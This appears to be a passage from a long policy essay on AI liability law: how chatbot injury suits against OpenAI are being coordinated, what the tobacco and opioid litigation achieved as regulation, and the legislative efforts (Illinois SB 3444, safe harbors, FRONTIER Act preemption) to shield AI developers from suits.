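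Suppose a family in a chatbot MDL is offered $200,000 to settle. It believes it has a 40 percent chance of winning $1 million at trial, so its claim is worth $400,000 on average. If it refuses the offer, its lawyer withdraws, and the judge may order it to produce its own expert reports within a few months. The experts shared by all the plaintiffs have finished their work, so new reports would cost $300,000. A new lawyer charging 40 percent would earn $160,000 on average, but would also face a 60 percent chance of losing the $300,000, an average loss of $180,000. No sensible lawyer would take the case on those terms, so the family accepts half of what its claim is worth.

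In *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation* (2017), Elizabeth Chamblee Burch, a law professor at the University of Georgia, and Margaret Williams found that the same lawyers repeatedly led product-related multidistrict litigation. Every settlement they examined that those lawyers had negotiated contained at least one term that helped the defendant end the litigation, and nearly all contained terms that increased the lead lawyers' fees.

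Her starkest example, in *Mass Tort Deals* (2019), is the litigation over Propulsid, another heartburn drug. Of the 6,012 plaintiffs who entered the settlement program, only 37 received any money. They shared about $6.5 million, while the lead lawyers received $27 million. Burch thinks that lawyers who expect to face the same opponents in the next case have reason to accept less for plaintiffs in exchange for higher fees. The Propulsid figures alone can't prove this, because a settlement would also pay few people if most claims were weak. Judges rarely examine these settlements as closely as class action settlements, so an outsider often can't tell which explanation is right.

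### The case for pooling

Many of these plaintiffs would have received nothing if their cases had not been pooled. Lawyers seeking to coordinate the first ChatGPT cases in California estimated that preparing eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 corporate employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses (petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). If that work cost $6 million, the cost per family would be $750,000 with eight families and $6,000 with a thousand.

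Pooling also narrows the gap between repeat players and plaintiffs who sue once. In the earlier example of 20 similar claims, better legal work was worth $20 million to the developer but only $1 million to the first hospital. If the hospitals act together, it is worth $20 million to them too. But their lead lawyers would gain only $1.6 million from an 8 percent deduction, so they would stop spending sooner than the developer would.

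Andrew Bradt and Theodore Rave, in *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side* (2019), defend the repeat players whom Burch criticizes. They argue that experienced lead lawyers know the defense firms, can finance a long case and can credibly threaten to take hundreds more cases to trial. This is a good reply to the complaint that the same lawyers keep leading mass cases, but a weaker reply to the complaint about settlement terms, because a strong negotiator can still put other interests ahead of the plaintiffs'.

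Companies also object to mass cases. *Twisted Blackjack* (2021), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, argues that defendants in large personal-injury MDLs have no way to check whether most of the claims are well grounded. A developer could face claims from thousands of people who saw a lawyer's advertisement but never had a serious injury. It might pay them all to end the case, and the total would then be a poor measure of the harm it had done.

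### Rule 16.1

For more than fifty years the federal rules of procedure had no rule specifically for multidistrict litigation, so judges largely improvised. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 16.1, which took effect on December 1, 2025, the judge should hold an early management conference and order the parties to report their views beforehand. Unless the judge decides otherwise, the report covers whether to appoint lead lawyers, what authority they should have, how they will keep the other lawyers informed, and how and when to pay them. It also covers how the two sides will exchange information about the factual basis for their claims and defenses, a topic that responds to the companies' complaint.

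The rule makes these choices visible at the start, when other lawyers can still object. But it uses "should" throughout, and it doesn't require the judge to review a private settlement or explain why the same lawyers are leading again, so it would do little to prevent another Propulsid. It also applies only in federal court, and the largest group of injury cases against an AI developer is in a California state court.

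### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

California's counterpart to an MDL is a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, or JCCP. One judge decides whether to coordinate the cases, and a different judge runs them. The state's chief justice, who chairs the Judicial Council, assigns the second judge, although each side may reject one judge without giving a reason. The judge who runs the cases has more power than a federal MDL judge because the statute provides for one judge to hear them "for all purposes," including trial.

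Seven plaintiffs petitioned for coordination on November 14, 2025, and OpenAI supported them. The Raines and First County Bank, both represented by the law firm Edelson, objected. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, the Connecticut woman whose son killed her. Judge Stephen Murphy heard arguments on January 30, 2026, and granted the petition. His written order of February 3 lists 12 cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) had counted 13, probably including one that Murphy left out because he had no proof that its parties were properly notified.

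The Raines had the most to lose from coordination. They had sued more than two months before the petitioners but now had to wait for them. Murphy's freeze on the 12 cases barred new motions over evidence and new challenges to the complaints. OpenAI had a motion for a stay due in court that month, which the order made unnecessary. A plaintiff can thus lose control of a case's timing and venue within six months.

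The proceeding, JCCP No. 5431, has since grown to 19 cases, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. More cases could join. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes suits that Mariah Hill and Garrett Works filed in San Francisco in October, alleging that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

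Rachel Lanier, one of the lead lawyers, also co-led the trial team that won K.G.M.'s verdict against Meta and YouTube, and she has worked on the talc and opioid cases. Burch worries about repeat players like her, but a family with no experience of trials would want a lawyer with her background. The trial judge's rulings on the product and speech defenses will govern all 19 cases unless the state appeals court in San Francisco disagrees. The petitioners gave this uniformity as a reason to coordinate, but it also means OpenAI would need to win on those defenses only once instead of 19 times.

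### Suits that stayed outside

The Connecticut killing also led to a federal case, which the estate of Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco with different lawyers. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case in favor of the state one, accusing the family of shopping for courts and trying to collect twice. OpenAI relied on *Colorado River* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that federal courts may sometimes defer to a parallel state case.

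Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the chatbot's design led to Adams's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it led to Soelberg's suicide. Two judges will therefore consider largely the same conversations, and neither has to follow the other. This is the kind of dispersion that tort law's defenders have in mind, though both sides will have to duplicate some work.

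The federal injury suits could still go before one judge if the panel created a multidistrict litigation (MDL) for them. The panel's June list of MDLs included one for copyright suits against OpenAI, with 18 pending cases, but none for chatbot injuries. The panel granted 19 requests for MDLs and refused 14 in the year to September 2025, so a request might not succeed.

The suits that eight states filed against OpenAI in their own courts in October are harder to bring before one judge. The federal panel can't transfer cases from state court, and California can't coordinate cases filed in other states, such as Idaho. OpenAI also can't move the suits to federal court merely because it is from another state, since the rule that allows this covers suits between citizens of different states, and a state doesn't count as a citizen. Unless OpenAI finds another ground, such as a claim that depends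 on federal law, eight judges will decide the cases separately.

### The social media MDL as a model

The litigation over social media and children is the closest guide to how the AI cases may develop. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Northern California oversees the federal MDL, which had 2,893 pending cases in June 2026. It includes suits by families, school districts, and more than 30 states that sued Meta together in 2023. Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles runs the parallel California proceeding, where K.G.M. won her verdict.

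With two judges in charge, companies couldn't settle the law by winning one ruling. Gonzalez Rogers and Kuhl disagreed about whether platform features are products and how far Section 230 protects endless feeds. New Mexico stayed out of the MDL and won its penalties against Meta in its own court. The eight states suing OpenAI are also suing in their own courts.

An MDL judge's ruling can also influence courts that don't have to follow it. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* notes that the Florida judge in *Garcia* cited a decision from the social media MDL when she treated a chatbot app as a product. The MDL judge's reasoning about Instagram thus helped shape the first major ruling on chatbot liability.

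### How much dispersion survives

About a dozen judges now have injury or consumer-protection cases against OpenAI. They sit in California's coordinated proceeding, in federal courts in California and Florida, and in the courts of nine states that have sued. That is far fewer than one judge and jury for each victim, but OpenAI can't escape liability by persuading just one of them. Even the judge in a large multidistrict litigation (MDL) has less freedom than an official who could withhold a license, because the judge can rule only on claims that plaintiffs bring and answers to an appeals court.

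The private lawyers are a more concentrated group than the judges. The few firms behind most of the chatbot cases would also negotiate most of the settlements, with little public oversight. Requiring judges to review global settlements and publish the lead lawyers' fees would help, without giving anyone power over which models a company could release.

Control would be least dispersed after a catastrophe, when thousands of people in many states would sue over one event. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers and fouled the Gulf coast with oil, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent the lawsuits, eventually more than 6,000, to Judge Carl Barbier in New Orleans. Under maritime law, Barbier decided without a jury that BP had been grossly negligent and bore 67 percent of the fault. After an AI disaster on land, plaintiffs would still have a right to a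 jury, but one judge would probably decide which experts that jury heard.

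## What did tobacco and opioid lawsuits achieve as regulation?

Twice in the past thirty years, mass litigation has set rules for a whole American industry. In 1998 the big cigarette companies accepted limits on their advertising to settle lawsuits by the states. Since 2021 opioid makers, distributors and pharmacies have accepted limits on how they sell painkillers. Cigarettes had no federal safety regulator when the states sued, whereas opioids were already regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Drug Enforcement Administration.

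### Forty years of defense victories

In the early 1950s, when nearly half of American adults smoked, the public began to read about studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer, which by mid-decade was killing more than 25,000 Americans a year. According to Engstrom and Rabin's *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (2021), a factory worker named Ira Lowe filed the first suit against a cigarette company in March 1954. Smokers and their families brought hundreds more over the next four decades, and none of them collected damages.

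The tobacco companies refused to settle any case. An internal R.J. Reynolds memo from 1980 explained that a single payment would attract thousands of other claimants. Defense lawyers questioned smokers' neighbors, former spouses and childhood friends. They questioned one New Jersey smoker, Rose Cipollone, for four days, and asked whether she bit her fingernails. Protective orders stopped plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing what they found, so each had to gather the evidence again.

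Cipollone's family won $400,000 at trial, but an appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal law on cigarette warning labels blocked most claims that the companies had failed to warn smokers, but not fraud claims. The family could have tried again, but its lawyers had already spent more than $500,000 on expenses and dropped the case. Most smokers who reached a jury lost because jurors thought they had chosen to smoke.

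### The states find a better claim

In 1993 whistleblowers began to release internal documents about tobacco companies' efforts to manipulate nicotine, hide health research and sell to children. The next year about sixty law firms put in $100,000 each to bring a class action for some 90 million addicted smokers. A federal appeals court broke up the class in 1996 because the smokers' claims depended on too many different state laws.

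In May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating poor smokers. Jurors had objected to compensating people who chose to smoke, but the companies couldn't use that argument against the state. Moore hired private lawyers for a share of the recovery, and most other states soon copied him.

Judges in Mississippi and Minnesota refused to dismiss the states' claims in 1995, and discovery produced documents showing that the companies had paid for misleading research and had cultivated teenagers as "replacement" smokers. In July 1997, 43 years after Lowe's suit, Mississippi secured the first large payment, settling for more than $3 billion less than a week before its trial. Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled next. In November 1998, before any state's case had reached a verdict, the other 46 states signed the Master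 Settlement Agreement, under which the four largest companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years.

### What the settlement changed

The tobacco settlement payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so they work like a tax. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, put the cost of all the state settlements at about 40 cents a pack, most of which smokers pay. They cite estimates that a 10 percent price increase cuts cigarette sales by 4 to 7 percent. If a pack cost $2, an extra 40 cents would cut sales by 8 to 14 percent.

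The agreement also banned advertising aimed at young people, billboards, cartoon characters and paid placement in films. Between 1998 and 2005, the companies' annual spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million to $10 million, after adjusting for inflation. Their total marketing budget still rose from $8 billion to $13 billion because they spent more on coupons and price discounts, which partly offset the price increase.

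The share of adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent in the early 1960s to about 14 percent in 2019, and the settlement can explain only a small part of that fall. Cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1964, the year the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Legislatures also raised prices more than the settlement did. Between 1998 and 2008, twenty states increased their cigarette taxes by at least $1 a pack.

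The tobacco settlement money did less for public health than the lawyers who won it had expected, because the agreement didn't say how states had to spend it. From 2000 to 2005, states put 3.5 percent of it into tobacco control and 23 percent into filling budget gaps. They gave $521 million to tobacco growers. In New York, some of the money bought sprinklers for a public golf course.

The disclosure terms worked much better. The companies had to support lifting the protective orders and put their documents online, and the archive now holds nearly 15 million of them. Historians, journalists and later plaintiffs have used it. In a separate federal suit filed in 1999, a judge found in 2006 that the companies had conspired to deceive the public and forbade them to label cigarettes "light" or "low tar."

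The tobacco lawsuits gave no one continuing authority over what went into a cigarette. The FDA claimed that authority in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress did so in 2009, 55 years after the first lawsuit.

### Protection for the companies that signed

The settling companies worried that new rivals would undercut them by selling cigarettes without the 40-cent cost. The agreement therefore pressed each state to pass a law making companies that hadn't signed set aside a similar sum for every pack. Viscusi and Hersch point out that a new company couldn't have taken part in the old deception, and that even the maker of a perfectly safe cigarette would have to pay. The advertising limits could also protect established brands, since new brands need advertising to become known.

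Sales figures don't clearly show the feared loss of competition. Philip Morris had 49 percent of the market in both 1998 and 2005, and the standard measure of concentration barely changed. Several discount brands gained market share.

The states had sued to punish Philip Morris, but after the settlement they stood to lose money if another plaintiff bankrupted it. By 2005 they had raised $16 billion by selling bonds backed by future tobacco payments. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion to smokers of "light" cigarettes, and the company had to post a $12 billion appeal bond. The states' tobacco bonds lost a fifth of their value because investors feared that Philip Morris would miss its next payment to the states.

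### Policy without a legislature

Viscusi, who has studied smoking for decades, objects mainly to how the companies and the states made these rules. A small group of attorneys general and company representatives secretly negotiated what amounted to a national cigarette tax, which no legislature had voted for, and advertising rules that the public had no chance to comment on. A legislature can repeal a bad tax, but the agreement has no end date and its charges are hard to reduce.

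The division of the money also looks political. Washington State's attorney general, Christine Gregoire, led the negotiations, and her state's share was 40 percent larger than its share of smoking-related medical costs. Kentucky, which grows tobacco, received a share 36 percent smaller than its share of those costs, while Alabama, which had refused to sue, received a slightly larger one. The private lawyers who represented Texas received $3.3 billion. Viscusi and Hersch say the states awarded contracts to private lawyers without open bidding.

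Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues, in *Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists*, call the alliance of attorneys general and trial lawyers "pernicious." The political scientist Martha Derthick argues that the tobacco policy legislatures and agencies made between 1964 and 1994 fitted the Constitution better than policy made through lawsuits, and that it was not ineffective. Smoking fell steadily after 1964, which supports her second point.

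Defenders of the suits answer that critics compare them with a legislative process that wasn't working. Luff (2015), in *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*, argues that courts have been better than other institutions at producing information about tobacco and can get around the barriers that block those institutions. In 1997 the companies and the states proposed a $368.5 billion deal that would have let the FDA regulate nicotine and given the industry broad protection from class actions. The deal needed legislation, which Congress never passed.

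That reply justifies the suits better than it justifies the settlement. Congress's failure explains why attorneys general went to court, but they could have recovered past medical costs and published the documents without making future competitors pay. Engstrom and Rabin defend a more modest role for litigation, as a way to expose what an industry knows, change public opinion and so make it easier for politicians to act against the industry. The later tax increases and the 2009 law are consistent with that account, although smoking was already becoming less popular.

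### Opioids and a regulator that failed

Opioid litigation began over OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's slow-release painkiller, which the FDA had approved in late 1995. The agency also let Purdue state that the slow release was "believed to reduce" the drug's appeal to abusers, a claim that no clinical trial had tested. Users soon learned to crush the pills and get the whole dose at once. Jackie Burton, a 28-year-old mother of two in Ohio, died of an overdose in April 1999. Her death was the first to lead to a suit against Purdue, which was filed in 2001.

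Patients and families had filed more than 1,400 suits against Purdue by early 2007. Courts often held that Purdue met its duty if it had warned the doctor. Some states also barred claims by people who had broken the law to get or use the drug. In December 2003 Purdue issued a press release headed "65-0," its record of dismissals. It reportedly spent about $400 million defending itself between 2001 and 2006. In 2007 it quietly paid $75 million to some 5,000 people, an average of $15,000 each.

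That May, Purdue also pleaded guilty to a federal felony for marketing OxyContin as less addictive than rival drugs. It paid more than $600 million, which the prosecutor said was 90 percent of its OxyContin profits during the offense. A company that expects to keep a tenth of its profits even if caught has little financial reason to stop. OxyContin sales rose from $1.5 billion in 2002 to almost $3 billion in 2009.

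Kentucky settled its own suit against Purdue for $24 million in 2015, on terms that required the attorney general to destroy the company's documents. This kept people outside the case from learning what the state had found, whereas the tobacco settlement had made the industry's documents public.

### The second wave

From 2014, states, counties, cities and tribes sued many companies besides Purdue, which had supplied only about 3 percent of the opioids prescribed between 2006 and 2012. The new defendants included large pharmacy chains and the three distributors that handled about 85 percent of the country's drug supply. Federal law already required distributors to report suspicious orders, so the plaintiffs were largely asking courts to enforce duties that regulators had not enforced well.

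In December 2017 the federal opioid cases went to one judge, Dan Polster in Cleveland, who eventually had about 2,700 of them. At the first hearing he said the other branches of government had "punted." He told the lawyers he wanted to reduce the supply of pills, not just move money around. Viscusi's criticism applies with more force here because Polster announced a policy goal before he had heard any evidence.

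In July 2021, 22 years after Burton's death, the three distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion. Walgreens, CVS and Walmart later agreed to pay about $13.8 billion in total, and the drug makers Teva and Allergan about $6.6 billion. With $7.4 billion from Purdue and its owners, the largest settlements come to about $54 billion, paid over as long as 18 years. Smaller deals add to that. New York has secured more than $3 billion, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*.

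The opioid negotiators had learned from the tobacco lawsuits, so the distributors' agreement requires states and local governments to spend at least 85 percent of the money on addiction treatment, prevention and similar measures. Each distributor used to see only its own sales. The agreement also requires them to pool their data on pharmacies' orders, so that a pharmacy can't hide large purchases by dividing them among suppliers.

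Even so, the suits came too late for most victims. Opioid overdoses killed about 50,000 Americans in 2019 and about 80,000 in 2022, mostly because of illegal fentanyl. Engstrom and Rabin had warned that opioids would be harder to control than cigarettes because people who lose access to pills can turn to the black market.

### Public nuisance in the high courts

Many of the opioid suits relied on public nuisance, the theory that Florida and four nonprofits are now using against AI developers. The theory appeals to governments because they don't have to prove which company's pills harmed which person. Courts have traditionally applied it to blocked roads and polluted rivers.

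Oklahoma was the first state to try an opioid case, and in 2019 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million. The state's supreme court reversed the judgment 5–1 in November 2021. It held that public nuisance doesn't cover making and selling lawful products, partly because the company had no control over the pills after it sold them. Malcolm (2021), in *Using Public Nuisance Law to “Solve” the Opioid Crisis*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that the political branches should deal with the crisis rather than the courts.

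In Ohio, a federal jury found three pharmacy chains liable to two counties, and Judge Polster ordered them to pay about $650 million. In December 2024 Ohio's supreme court ruled that the state's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products. By then the largest companies had agreed to their national settlements, partly to avoid the risk of losing on a theory that two high courts later rejected.

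The Oklahoma ruling's point about control would help a developer that runs an AI model on its own computers much less than it helped a pill maker, because the developer still controls the model while customers use it. Under the Ohio ruling, a plaintiff who persuades a court that an AI model is a product may lose the right to bring a public nuisance claim over it. The nonprofits sued in California, where the law is more favorable to such claims. In 2017, an appeals court there upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but the companies didn't settle until 2019, 19 years after the suit began.

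### Purdue's bankruptcy

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, which halted the suits against it. Its owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company in the years before and did not file for bankruptcy themselves. They offered $4.3 billion toward a plan that would have protected them from all future civil suits over opioids, including suits by people who rejected the deal.

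The bankruptcy court approved Purdue Pharma's plan in 2021. Eight states and the District of Columbia objected, and a federal judge threw it out that December (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today*, 2026). The Sacklers then raised their offer to as much as $6 billion, and an appeals court approved the revised plan. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy court can't cancel claims against owners who aren't bankrupt without the claimants' consent.

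The parties negotiated again, and a judge approved a new plan in November 2025. It took effect on May 1, 2026. The Sacklers will pay about $6.5 billion over 15 years and Purdue about $900 million, and claimants who refuse the deal can still sue the family. Purdue and the Sacklers must also publish more than 30 million documents. Knoa Pharma, which replaced Purdue, belongs to a nonprofit foundation, can't advertise opioids or lobby, and answers to an independent monitor.

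The Sackler family, which owned Purdue Pharma, is paying about $2.2 billion more than it first offered because a few states could refuse a deal that most others had accepted. That is a strong argument for dividing enforcement among many parties. Individual victims gained much less. Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity* puts their share at $865 million, about 12 percent of the total, and mentions their frustration with the obstacles to payment.

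### What would carry over to AI

Internal documents, such as a developer's safety tests and staff messages, would matter at least as much in AI cases. The contrast between the tobacco archive and Kentucky's destroyed files suggests that attorneys general should refuse any settlement that keeps such records from the public. But AI documents may be less damaging, because developers already openly discuss many of the dangers, whereas cigarette companies denied the dangers of smoking for decades.

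States can sue AI developers as they sued tobacco and opioid companies, and nine have already sued OpenAI. Their involvement brings the risks that Viscusi describes. Suppose the leading developers settled by giving the states 2 percent of their revenue every year. A developer with $50 billion in sales would pay $1 billion a year, and state budgets would come to depend on its growth. If the deal also charged companies that had never harmed anyone, a few attorneys general and established developers would set the price of entering the industry. They would have some of the power that critics fear a licensing agency would have, with fewer procedural limits.

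Juries will probably be more sympathetic to some AI victims than they were to smokers. The tobacco companies' most reliable defense was that smokers had chosen to smoke, but the Ohio hospital never chose to use the agent that broke into its computers. Developers can still use this defense against chatbot users, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit.

Cigarettes injured thousands of people every year, so researchers could gather medical evidence by comparing smokers with nonsmokers, and states could add up hospital bills they had already paid. Chatbot injuries might eventually be common enough for similar studies. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no cases to study and no past costs for a state to recover.

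Cigarettes also changed little between the first suit and the settlement, so a rule made in 1998 still suited the product that had harmed Lowe. But AI developers replace their models within a year or two. The first multibillion-dollar opioid settlement came 20 years after Burton's family sued. At that pace, litigation that began with the Raines' suit against OpenAI would end in 2045.

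## Can AI companies obtain laws that shield them from suits?

Some AI developers and their allies have sought protection from lawsuits before any jury has returned a verdict against them, whereas cigarette companies had faced 43 years of lawsuits before they asked Congress for protection from class actions.

Legislators can shield AI companies in several ways. A safe harbor protects a company that meets stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan. A cap limits what victims can collect, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents. Preemption lets federal law displace state law, which could include the state tort rules behind almost every claim against an AI developer.

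Congress has used all of these tools. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 sends claims first to a no-fault fund, which pays at most $250,000 for a death, and bars suits arguing that a vaccine should have had a safer design. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, and it ended suits that were already pending. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's approval of a catheter barred the state-law claims of a patient injured when it burst in his artery. The vaccine law gave victims a fund, and the FDA had reviewed the catheter before doctors used it, but the gun law gave victims nothing in exchange for blocking their suits.

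### Washington against the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed a narrower shield that June. Her RISE Act would protect developers from suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make mistakes using the developers' AI tools. Developers would have to publish a model's specifications and known limits, and they would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or fraudulently. A patient whose doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis could still sue the doctor but usually not the developer, even though the developer is better placed to fix the fault. Congress has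 not passed the bill.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued at the time. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement declaring that federal law already overrides some state AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

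Political and legal pressure can weaken or block state AI laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 while suits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending. In February, the White House told the Utah Senate that a frontier AI bill was "unfixable," and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). These efforts targeted regulatory statutes, not ordinary negligence claims.

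The legislative framework that the White House published on March 20, 2026, came closer to tort law. It recommended that Congress set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and stop states from penalizing developers for other people's illegal use of their models. If Congress enacted that limit on states and judges treated damages as a penalty, the families suing OpenAI over mass shootings could lose their cases. So could a hospital that sued a developer after a criminal used the developer's agent to hold its records for ransom.

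### The Illinois shield

The most direct attempt to limit liability for catastrophes was SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced on February 4. It covered "critical harms," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

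A developer would not be liable for such a disaster unless it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model was released, and publish a report on its risk assessments. The developer would write the protocol itself, and nobody would have to check whether it was adequate. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

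If the agent that broke into the Ohio hospital had instead caused $10 million in property damage at each of 99 Illinois hospitals, the total would be $990 million, and every hospital could sue for negligence. At 150 hospitals, the total would be $1.5 billion, and a merely careless developer would owe them nothing. The shield would thus remove the financial incentive to take care against the accidents that most need preventing.

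OpenAI supported the bill, and a spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this support as a change in strategy, because the company had until then mostly opposed restrictive bills instead of promoting protective ones.

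Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from suits, and that its head of state government relations called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card." Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and make developers liable when their models kill or injure children. Anthropic's own consumer terms cap damages, so it doesn't oppose every limit on liability.

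Weil told Munis that SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in return for very little. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, pointed out that the law on highly dangerous activities usually ignores the defendant's state of mind, but the bill would require victims to prove recklessness or intent. The Secure AI Project, which campaigned against the bill, polled people in Illinois and found 90 percent opposed to exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The poll is weak evidence because an advocacy group ran it and few people would say yes to a question put that way.

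The bill never reached a floor vote. BillTrack50 shows that on May 22 the Illinois Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, where bills that miss a deadline usually stay. Illinois lawmakers passed a different bill that month, SB 315, which requires more transparency about the largest models.

### When a safe harbor helps

One argument for a better-designed safe harbor is that it sets the standard of care in advance. Under negligence law, a developer learns what reasonable care required only after an accident, from jurors who know how badly things turned out. A safe harbor can also reward developers for letting outsiders inspect their models, which they may otherwise avoid for fear of being sued.

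California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have given AI developers a defense in suits over injuries and property damage if a private body under state oversight had certified their model. Ball proposed a similar scheme the same year.

Whether such a defense makes people safer depends on how much the developer would expect to pay without it. Suppose a model causes $50 million of expected harm a year. An audit costing $20 million would prevent $36 million of it, and a further precaution costing $5 million would prevent another $8 million. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm buys both. With a safe harbor for audited models, it buys the audit, owes nothing for the remaining $14 million of harm, and skips the precaution, which leaves society $3 million worse off.

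If victims collect for only half the harm, the result reverses. The audit would save the developer $18 million in liability and the precaution would save $4 million, so the developer buys neither. With the safe harbor, the audit removes the developer's entire $25 million in expected liability, so the developer buys it, and society gains $16 million. Safe harbors therefore make the most sense for harms that victims can rarely trace or afford to sue over, such as small frauds, and less sense for a hospital break-in.

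These figures assume a competent audit. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, lenient certifiers will attract the most customers. A certificate can also become outdated within months as developers discover new ways that models fail. A milder rule would presume that a certified developer had been careful but let the hospital prove otherwise. This would give developers less certainty but still leave them a reason to fix dangers the auditors missed.

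### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill has no safe harbor for developers, but its preemption clause could matter nearly as much. The bill began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

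According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would also have barred people harmed by a model from suing the licensed organizations that audited it. An auditor that can't be sued for missing a danger has less reason to look hard for it, although the government could revoke its license.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). A letter from 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use the clause to challenge state laws in court.

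Obernolte and Trahan narrowed it before introducing the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power comparable to one in the AI Kill Switch Act.

Section 9 bars states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that puts new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports, or disclosure about catastrophic risks. It doesn't mention tort or common law. This is a risk for plaintiffs because the Supreme Court said in *Riegel* that when Congress displaces state "requirements," the word normally includes duties created by judges, and a verdict that punishes a company for failing to warn in effect requires it to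 warn.

The Ohio hospital's negligence claim should still be safe. It concerns how the developer built and released its agent, which falls outside the three areas. Section 9 also preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, and negligence law applies to everyone.

A claim that the developer should have published alarming test results is less likely to survive, since disclosure is one of the three areas. The hospital would answer that the duty to warn is also a general rule. The developer might reply that once a judge spells out that duty as publishing a model's safety evaluations, it applies only to AI companies. A sentence preserving common-law claims would help the hospital but might not be enough. The federal auto safety law has such a sentence, yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag because the suit conflicted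 with the government's plan to phase in different kinds of restraints.

State laws written specifically for AI could be at greater risk. A strict liability statute like Rhode Island's would probably stand, because paying for injuries isn't disclosure, auditing or reporting. But the audit rules that the bill forbids include any requirement related to catastrophic risk that a developer get outside "approval" before releasing a model. If a state adopted Weil's proposal to ban deploying dangerous models without insurance, developers could argue that the insurer's consent was such an approval.

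The drafting also leaves unclear which state laws the ban covers. It applies only to "new" obligations, which could mean those enacted after the bill. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists as targets three measures that states had already passed: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that nothing ties the ban to the bill's federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, perhaps on free-speech grounds, the ban could remain in force with no federal rules to replace the state laws.

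### Floor preemption and the new majorities

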